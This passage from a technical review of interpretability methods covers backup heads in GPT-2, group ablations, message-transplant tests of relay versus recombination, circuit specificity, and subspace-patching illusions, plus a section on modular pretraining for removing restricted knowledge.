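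Removing the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The direct contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39, so the known backups account for only about half of the increase among the remaining heads. The circuit also includes heads that normally lower the correct name's score, and much of the rest may come from those heads lowering it less.

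#### Does the method find the right heads?

Gong and colleagues' ranking of the 141 heads other than the name movers scored 0.941, as reported earlier, where 0.5 is chance. Standard attribution methods estimate how much each head contributes to the answer in the intact model, and the best of them scored 0.665. Ordinary single-head ablation scored 0.603. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, because this also ranks heads highly if they mattered all along. Two gradient methods improved to 0.911 and 0.938 when the researchers took the same before-and-after difference.

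Even with a score of 0.941, the top of the list contains many errors. Only four of the eight known backups ranked among the top eight heads, and about six ranked among the top 20. Some of the other high-ranking heads may be undocumented backups, but an experimenter should treat the list as candidates for further tests.

To check whether any large disturbance would activate the same heads, the researchers tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the margin and in how far they moved the output. With these sets as S, the score for ranking the known backups on new prompts fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the backups respond to losing the name movers in particular.

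Freezing heads at their intact outputs tests whether their response to the removal helps maintain the behaviour. With the name movers removed, freezing the known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Freezing the method's own top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the latter figure varied widely. Freezing eight heads chosen for rising and falling with the name movers lowered it by 1.97, even though only three of them were known backups. A large loss therefore shows that the frozen heads helped maintain the behaviour, but not that they were the missing module's backups.

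#### Using it on a module that failed a gate

The method needs a starting set S. An experimenter with a single module that failed a gate can use that module as S and look for others whose effect grows when it is missing. One module can be enough, since Gong and colleagues still scored 0.94 when S contained only one of the three name movers. Including unrelated modules in S is more harmful than leaving out relevant ones. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers reduced the score to 0.74.

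Evidence from other settings is weaker, because only this one circuit has a documented list of backups. In 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, a head's growth score agreed with how much repair it contributed, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing ten heads chosen by the method, along with the original set, did more damage than removing ten random heads. But in three of those models, removing ten heads chosen by ordinary single-head ablation did even more damage. A module may still be redundant if the scan finds no partner for it.

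### Removing groups and pairs

The experimenter can also remove a whole group of modules without knowing which ones compensate for which. Kousar and Zia used mean ablation to do this with the six Mamba blocks and the six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision model. The table gives the losses in percentage points of accuracy.

| | Six Mamba blocks | Six attention blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of single-block losses | 1.06 | 2.96 |
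| Loss when removed together | 3.90 | 20.58 |
| Ratio, real ablation | 3.67 | 6.96 |
| Loss from the group null | 1.80 | 7.81 |
| Ratio, group null | 1.62 | 2.52 |

The group null applies a size-matched perturbation at every block in the group. Its ratio is the joint loss divided by the sum of the losses from the single-block nulls.

When the experimenter removes several real blocks, the perturbations may point in similar directions and add up in the stream. Two perturbations of norm 1 have a combined norm of 2 if they point the same way, but only 1.41 if they are at right angles. Shuffling each block's channels in a different order tends to destroy this alignment, which makes the group null too mild. Kousar and Zia therefore also used one shared order for all blocks in the same stage of the network, which changes the perturbations' directions but preserves the angles between them.

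For the attention blocks, the null lowered performance by 4.22 points with separate orders and by 7.81 points with shared ones, the figure in the table. The real ablation still lowered performance by 12.77 points more than the aligned null, with a 95 percent interval from 12.45 to 13.09. It also caused a larger drop than the aligned null in the two larger models. Across all three sizes, the drop from real group ablations was between 3.67 and 8.44 times the sum of the drops from single ablations, compared with 1.39 to 2.52 times for aligned nulls.

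Most of the damage from ablating the blocks together therefore depends on what they compute, which the single-block tests largely missed. Kousar and Zia did not freeze the remaining blocks during these tests, so we cannot tell duplication from backup using their figures. The difference between Mamba and attention blocks could again come from their position in the network.

Results for pairs were less clear. For each of the 66 pairs among the 12 blocks, Kousar and Zia measured the loss from removing both blocks and subtracted the losses from removing each one alone. In nine pairs, removing both caused a significantly larger loss than the two single losses combined. All nine pairs consisted of blocks of the same type, and seven consisted of neighbours. Two pairs of neighbours of different types showed no significant interaction, so being adjacent is not enough to produce one.

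They then ran nulls on the four strongest pairs. The extra loss nearly disappeared with separate shuffles, which seemed to show that it depended on content, but most of it came back with aligned shuffles. Only the pair L2B4 and L2B5 still showed a significantly larger loss than its null, by 0.84 points. Removing L2B4 alone had done no more damage than its nulls, so the pair result is the first sign that the network uses what L2B4 computes.

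### The cost of joint tests, and whether they simply break the network

Testing every combination of heads soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues instead fix the set S, so each candidate head needs only two runs of its own, plus two runs shared by all candidates. Scoring 141 heads therefore takes 284 runs over the prompts. With 48 prompts on one GPU, the scoring took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

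Measuring each candidate's interaction with each name mover separately would have taken about twice as many runs and missed any effect that appears only when several name movers are removed. In that comparison the ranking was slightly worse, at 0.927. However, the score gives only the total of all these interactions, so it doesn't show which name mover a backup replaces.

If the experimenter has no starting set, it makes sense to remove groups first, such as all the heads in one layer, and subdivide a group only if its joint loss is clearly larger than both the sum of the single losses and the group null. Estimating the nulls requires repeated random draws, and testing many groups requires the same correction as testing many single modules.

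A more basic objection is that removing enough of any network will break it, so large joint damage proves little. The MambaVision results partly support this. Random perturbations also did more damage together than separately, and they accounted for most of the extra loss in three of the four strongest pairs. Comparing each joint removal with an aligned null, or with other sets of modules matched for size and for the effect of removing each module alone, addresses the objection. The group results still hold under that comparison.

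Gong and colleagues illustrate why more damage is not better evidence. When they removed the name movers and the eight known backups, GPT-2 small still chose the right name 71 percent of the time. When they removed the name movers and eight heads chosen by a gradient method instead of the backups, accuracy fell to 18 percent, though none of those eight was a known backup. The second removal also disturbed predictions on unrelated text about five times as much, with a KL divergence of 0.47 compared with 0.09. Measuring damage on unrelated inputs takes little compute and can show that a joint removal has broken something more general.

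### Modules built to hold a capability

In an ordinary network, training may put the same knowledge in several places. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by deciding in advance where knowledge should go. The work, by AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, is meant to let a developer switch off dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, for most users while keeping it for a few.

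They add small modules to each feed-forward layer of a transformer, one for each restricted topic, alongside a larger core. When the model trains on text about a topic, the core and that topic's module both help to predict the next word. Every batch of this text updates the module, but only some batches update the core and the other shared weights (30 percent in one experiment and 50 percent in another). General text always updates the shared weights, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on so that the model works with or without it. Removing a module later therefore puts the network in a state that was common in training, which avoids the usual out-of-distribution objection to zeroing.

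Roland and colleagues judge the removal by comparing the resulting model with a separate model that never trained on the topic. This comparison is useful for detecting redundancy because, if the shared weights held a copy of the topic's knowledge, the model would predict the topic better than the comparison model even without the module.

Each score is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict the topic equally well. In a test on children's stories, a model with the right module switched on scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters. With the module for stories about deadlines removed, it scored 0.61 on those stories, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on them. The test gives no sign of a spare copy of the module. However, the core was slightly narrower than the comparison model's feed-forward layers, which may have lowered the 0.61 a little.

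A score of 0.61 means that the model without the module predicts deadline stories as well as an ordinary model does after 61 percent of its training. The score is far from zero because most of what the model needs, such as vocabulary and grammar, comes from the other stories. Removing the module takes away roughly what the model learned from the deadline stories, and leaves whatever it could learn about the topic from other text.

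Removal might also leave knowledge in the network that no longer affects its output but could be brought back with a little further training. Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 800 million parameters, trained on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. After removing a topic, they trained each model on about 500,000 tokens of text about it. These models improved about as little as models that had never seen the topic. A model treated with an unlearning method, which is meant to suppress knowledge after training, returned almost to the level of a model trained on everything, so its low score before the extra training was not evidence that the knowledge was gone.

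That test represents an attacker with limited means. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text or computing power would achieve partial recovery even from models that never trained on the topic. They tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and note that Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

They also trained models of several sizes. Removing the virology module put larger models further behind ordinary models of the same size, but after the removal, larger models were still better at virology than smaller ones. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release without the module therefore has to test what it can still do, as well as how much ability it lost.

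## Testing whether the module's content is used and for which tasks

If a behaviour fails when a module is removed, the network depends on that module, but the module's role is still unknown. It may compute the answer, pass on an answer computed elsewhere, or only keep the rest of the network working. To distinguish these roles, an experimenter has to change the content of the module's output instead of removing the output. To find out whether the module serves one task or many, the experimenter also has to compare results across tasks.

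### Three roles behind one failure

Suppose a network with two modules answers the question "Where is the football?" One module, the source, stores in its memory who holds each object. The other, the receiver, stores where each person is. The source sends a message to the receiver, which produces the answer, and cutting the channel between them makes the network fail.

He and Wu, whose small language models work this way, point out that this failure could have either of two opposite explanations. In what they call recombination, the message identifies the holder, and the receiver still has to look up that person's location. In what they call relay, the source also has access to the locations and sends the finished answer, which the receiver only forwards.

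It is harder to establish that a module's role is to keep the network in working order. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) zeroed attention heads that they had linked to step-by-step reasoning on arithmetic word problems in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. Accuracy fell, but so did the model's ability to produce numbers and to keep the worked example in the prompt separate from the new question. Either failure could lower the score even if a head took no part in the arithmetic. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes another candidate, a head in Llama-3.2-3B that appears in the circuits for all six tasks studied. It directs 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the body of the prompt, so it is unlikely to retrieve task-specific information.

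### A transplant with three possible answers

He and Wu distinguish relay from recombination by transplanting a message. They run the network on one input, the recipient, but replace the source's message with the one it produced on another input, the donor. In the recipient, the football is with Jeff in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

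| What the receiver does with the donor's message | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Relays the answer it contains | Kitchen |
| Combines it with its own memory | Hospital |

The last answer is correct for neither input. The receiver can reach it only by taking Bill from the message and Bill's location from its own records. The full protocol has five steps:

1. Zero the channel, and compare questions that need both memories with questions that need only one. Only the first kind should suffer.
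2. Choose pairs of inputs for which the three predicted answers differ. Use only the facts in the inputs to choose them, never the model's outputs, and keep the cases that the model gets wrong.
3. Record the source's message on the donor, insert it in the recipient's run, and let every later step respond freely.
4. Compare the complete answer with the three predictions.
5. If the receiver recombines, test how the message changes what it retrieves from its own memory.

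An ordinary transplant uses a donor that differs only in the source's facts. In the example, Bill would hold the football but still be in the hospital. Relay and recombination both predict "hospital" in this case, so the result would show that the message affects the answer, but not which module worked out the answer.

### Calibration on networks built to relay or recombine

Before relying on the test, He and Wu tried it on four small networks whose design determined how each network reached its answer. In two, the part that writes the answer receives only the source's message, so the source must work out the whole answer. In the other two, the source sends information about the person and the receiver looks up the location.

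All four networks answered every test question correctly. Zeroing the channel left the two relay networks with 27 and 62 right answers out of 1,024, and the two recombination networks with 269 and 262. The transplant changed every output in all four. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy, ablation and whether the transplant had any effect would reach the same conclusion about both designs. The three-answer comparison distinguished them, because the relay networks gave the donor's answer in all 2,048 cases and the recombination networks gave the hybrid answer in all 2,048.

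### What the trained models did

The main experiment used four language models, each with 6.9 million parameters, that He and Wu built to study Global Workspace Theory. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to specialised processes that use it. The models' modules can communicate only through such a broadcast.

The models answered 98 percent of the questions that needed both memories. After a transplant, they gave the hybrid answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97.2 percent), the donor's answer in 1.0 percent, and the original answer in 0.7 percent. Without a transplant, they gave the hybrid answer in 0.4 percent of cases. Replacing a message with itself changed nothing, and neither did a transplant at a point that no later step reads.

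The receiver selects records from its memory using vectors called queries, so the researchers also tested whether the message affects the answer through these queries. When they kept the transplanted message but restored the queries from the original run, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original message and installed only the queries from the transplant run, the output matched that of the full transplant in 2,047 cases.

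Restoring the queries shows that the effect requires them to change, and installing them shows that this change is sufficient. An effect that needed both a new message and new queries would pass the restoration test but fail the installation test. Random query changes of the same size undid the transplant's effect in only 16 of the 2,015 cases the transplant had changed. With another donor, in which a third person, Cara, received the football, installing the queries produced Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases. The message therefore works by determining whose record the receiver retrieves.

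A network's design doesn't determine which method it learns. In the earlier pair of models that differed only in their training data, the source could read both memories. For one of them, He and Wu kept replacing the receiver's records with random ones during training, so only the source could learn to find the answer. An ordinary transplant produced the donor's answer in all 512 cases in both models. The three-answer transplant produced the donor's answer in all 512 cases in the model trained with random records, and a hybrid answer in all 512 in the other. Replacing the records on a quarter of the relevant training examples was enough to make four further models mostly relay. With intact records, models in which the source could have computed everything still recombined in 97 percent of cases.

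### Why zeroing left accuracy below the receiver's own ceiling

Zeroing the broadcast reduced accuracy on the questions that needed both memories to between 21 and 27 percent. The best possible guesser with access only to the question and the receiver's memory would score higher, at 46 to 53 percent. Those two sources don't establish who holds the football, but the guesser can still choose the likelier answers, partly because each group of test inputs uses only three arrangements of who holds what.

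The trained models did not need to learn this kind of guessing, because the broadcast was always available in training on these questions. The receiver learned to retrieve the record that the broadcast pointed to. Without a usable message, its queries no longer select the right person, and accuracy is about what picking one of the four locations at random would give. He and Wu conclude only that training determines how strongly a model depends on the broadcast, but this explanation fits their results with the queries. In four models with less training, replacing the broadcast with its mean or with a broadcast resampled from another input left accuracy as far below the ceiling as replacing it with zeros did.

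Zeroing the message lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 points, but only part of that drop came from losing the information in the message. The models ended up 23 to 29 points below what the remaining information allowed, because the receiver had never learned to work without the message. As with Tian's genetic networks, a model trained without the channel might lose much less.

A model can develop this dependence even when it doesn't need to. In one variant, the receiver could read both memories and answer without help, yet zeroing the broadcast lowered its score by 75 points.

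### Channels that ablation misjudges

A network can also have a broadcast and hardly use it. He and Wu trained two models in which a single module read all the records and the output layer could read the shared workspace directly. Both models answered every test question correctly. Zeroing the broadcast to the modules, or replacing it with a donor's, changed none of 2,048 outputs. Even when a second signal, which told the modules the goal of the question, was also zeroed, 2,017 answers were still right, because the module that read the records was doing both look-ups itself.

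These models did use the workspace, since they lost 405 of the 2,048 answers when it was hidden from the output layer. "Unused" therefore describes only the route from the workspace to the modules. A norm gate on the modules' inputs would probably have passed the broadcast even though the modules didn't use it, because zeroing the broadcast removes a vector that is normally present.

Ablation led to the opposite error in two models with a second, replaceable route between the modules. The researchers had zeroed the workspace on half of the training examples so that the models would learn to work with either route.

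| Intervention (512 cases per model) | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with no intervention | 364 | 363 |
| Answers lost by zeroing the workspace | 22 | 6 |
| Answers lost by resampling the workspace | 96 | 84 |
| Answers lost by zeroing both routes | 244 | 216 |
| Outputs moved to the hybrid answer by a transplant | 76 | 134 |
| Outputs moved to the hybrid answer by noise of the same size | 3 | 2 |

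The transplant shows that the models use the workspace's content, although zeroing suggests the workspace is almost unnecessary. Resampling also shows that the content is used, probably because training had prepared the models for a missing message but not for a false one. The transplant moved far fewer outputs in these models than in the main models, which makes sense because the second route still supplied the recipient's own facts. Transplanting three successive messages moved 158 and 211 outputs.

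Experimenters can run the same test in an ordinary transformer if they know where the relevant message is. He and Wu asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, who owned an object, and the model answered with a name. They then showed it a table of names and locker codes and asked for the code of the person it had just named. They treated the activation at that name as the message and replaced it at layer 4 with the activation from a donor run in which someone else was the owner.

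After the transplant, the model gave the hybrid answer (the new owner's code in the original table) in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12. It gave the donor's own code in only 11, up from 5. The researchers then ran two tests on the attention patterns with which the model reads the table, restoring them in one and installing them in the other. Both tests succeeded in 70 of the 72 cases that the transplant had changed, compared with 2 for random patterns that differed by the same amount.

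The success rate of 71 in 128, or 55 percent, is well below the 97.2 percent in the purpose-built models. Qwen2.5 answered only 100 of the 128 questions correctly before any intervention, and it had other ways to identify the owner. It still answered 69 correctly when the name's keys and values were replaced with their means at every layer. The larger obstacle for most experimenters is that they must guess what the module's output means before they can construct inputs for which the three predictions differ.

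### Is the module specific to one task?

A module that contributes content to one task may contribute to many others. The five heads in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* may be an example. In the first run, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 nats on copying and about 0.27 on addition, but about 8 percent of random sets of five heads showed a difference at least that large (p = 0.078). The evidence that the five heads mattered more for copying than for addition did not hold up in the larger run (p = 0.274).

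The comparison did favour copying in the smaller DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001), but addition is a poor control task because both models get every sum wrong. A change in the log-probability of the right answers can show that the heads affect predictions on this kind of text, but it is weak evidence of whether they help the model add. A better control is a task the model does about as well as the target task.

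Huang ranks causal claims in five levels, from weakest to strongest: a correlation, information decodable from an activation, an effect of an intervention, a contribution specific to a task, and an account of the mechanism. The heads in GPT-2 small reach the third level, because removing them had a larger effect than removing the random control heads.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured specificity for six tasks and five models. For each task, it compared the damage from ablating the task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating the circuits of the other tasks:

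specificity gap = loss on task A without A's circuit − average loss on task A without another task's circuit

For circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another, so removing another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. For circuits made of individual neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

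Overlap between the circuits explains much of the difference. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Removing only the components that one task did not share with another usually damaged other tasks as much as the task whose components were removed. Addition was the exception. Removing its unshared components reduced accuracy on addition by 95 percent of its original value, compared with an average of 25 percent for the other tasks.

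Neuron circuits have a different weakness, in that they vary widely between examples of the same task. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 percent of the important neurons on any one example, compared with 78 to 89 percent for heads and blocks, depending on the method. Testing a few neurons may therefore detect something that only some examples of the task need, while testing a whole block may detect something that every task needs.

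### Double dissociation

Even a clear difference between two tasks can mislead if one is easier to disrupt. Suppose removing module M impairs performance on a difficult reasoning task but not on a simple grammar task. M may be specialised for reasoning, or the reasoning task may fail after almost any damage. A double dissociation addresses this by adding a second module, N, whose removal impairs grammar but not reasoning, since the reasoning task's fragility can't explain both results.

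Han and colleagues ablated the neurons chosen for one of their 46 tasks and tested the model on another. Averaged over six language models, accuracy fell by 25.9 percent when both tasks came from the same area and by 2.5 percent when they came from different areas.

| Neurons ablated | Loss on other tasks in the same area | Loss on tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
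| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The models' written answers showed the same separation. Without the language neurons, the models made grammar and word-form errors but mostly still reasoned correctly. Without the physical-reasoning neurons, they wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

Tasks in one area also share vocabulary, which could produce overlapping neurons without shared reasoning. The researchers therefore repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of words but could not solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the other tasks but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Separating the kinds of reasoning therefore seems to depend on being able to do the tasks. These results are consistent with the large specificity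 gaps for neuron circuits, but provide little evidence about whether a whole head or layer would be equally specific.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Removing a part can impair one task and spare others even in a system with no specialised parts. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502 microprocessor. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

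Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing one of the remaining transistors sometimes stopped only one game. By the usual reasoning, the processor contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, and the two groups form a double dissociation.

Jonas and Kording call that reading "grossly misleading". Engineers know how this processor works, and its transistors implement simple operations such as adding binary digits. A game fails if it uses an operation that depends on the missing transistor. Any other game that used that operation would fail too, so the apparent specialisation depends on which games the experimenter tried.

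The study suggests two precautions. The first is to test the module on other tasks that should need the same operation. Han and colleagues did a version of this when they chose neurons on one task and measured the damage on others. The damage carried over within each area. The second is to use tasks that isolate one operation. Jonas and Kording expected removal to be more informative if the processor could repeat a single mathematical operation at every step. He and Wu's questions come close to this, because some need one look-up and others need the same look-up plus another.

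### Can a transplant switch on a dormant pathway?

Transplants have their own weakness when they replace only part of a module's activation. Researchers often look for a single direction, or a small subspace, that represents one piece of information, and copy only that part of the activation from the donor. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can change behaviour through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

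Their simplest example is a network with one input x and three internal units. The units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but dormant, since it is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

A recipient with x = 1 has unit values (1, 0, 1), and a donor with x = 5 has (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The recipient's value along this direction is 1/√2 and the donor's is 5/√2. Copying the donor's value adds (4/√2) · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0), so the recipient's units become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's, although the patch didn't change the third unit, which carries x to the output. This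 happens because the first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and patching along the combined direction turns that difference into a change in the second unit, which affects the output.

Grant and colleagues later described a three-unit classifier with a similar fault. An intervention gave the expected label by switching on a unit that natural inputs leave at zero.

#### The evidence from GPT-2

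Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They found, by training, the direction that best transferred information about which name came first. They then measured the percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong name that the patch removed. A figure above 100 percent means the wrong name came out ahead on average.

| What they patched | Feed-forward block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
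|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The feed-forward block has 3,072 internal values but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions cannot affect anything later. Most of the trained direction's effect in the block depended on a part that is disconnected in this way. Copying the whole activation from the donor made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the direction carries the information. The researchers even found an effective direction in the block after replacing its weights with random matrices.

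They found the same problem in experiments on factual recall. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching one direction could change the city in which the model placed the Eiffel Tower, while patching the whole activation at the same point had a negligible effect. A successful edit to a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part also makes genuine directions fail the test. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), which splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The output weights cancel the first piece. Patching along the second moves the output from 1 to 1.8, while patching along the whole direction moves it to 5, so the genuine direction keeps only 20 percent of its effect.

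The objection is sound for that network, although the figure depends on the method of calculation. The same arithmetic leaves the misleading direction with 40 percent of its effect, so the check ranks the wrong candidate higher. If the remaining piece is rescaled to length 1, which is how the original paper defines patching along a direction, both candidates keep their full effect. Only one direction in this network reaches the output, so the check has nothing to distinguish. A block with 768 connected dimensions has more directions to compare.

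Wu and colleagues also argue that the 46.7 percent figure overstates the patch's effect, because the patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 percent of cases. They take this as a failure to find any relevant structure in the block. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several such components together could change the answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that each direction in the experiments on facts came from a single pair of facts and might not work for any other.

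They also claim more broadly that these effects are ordinary consequences of how networks represent information and should not be called illusions. This is partly a dispute about words. Copying the block's whole activation did not transfer the name information, and an experimenter who wants to know what a module normally contributes can rely on that result because it doesn't involve the disputed check. An alternative explanation is that two parts of the block both carry the information and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but implausible as a general explanation, since they expect to find such directions in many blocks.

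It is therefore safer to transplant a module's whole output first, and to distrust a trained direction if it has a much larger effect than the whole output. He and Wu transplanted complete messages that the source had produced itself, and trained no direction. Their transplants still created a new combination by putting a donor's message into a recipient's run. To test whether this mattered, they gave each model a real input containing the combined facts, with Bill holding the football in the hospital. The model's answer matched its answer after the transplant in 2,021 of 2,048 cases.

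The models with less training provide a stricter test because they make more mistakes. Transplants in these models failed to produce the hybrid answer in 677 cases. In at least 537 of those, the model gave the same wrong answer as it did on the real combined input. An artificial pathway might produce the right answers, but it would be unlikely to also reproduce the model's usual errors.
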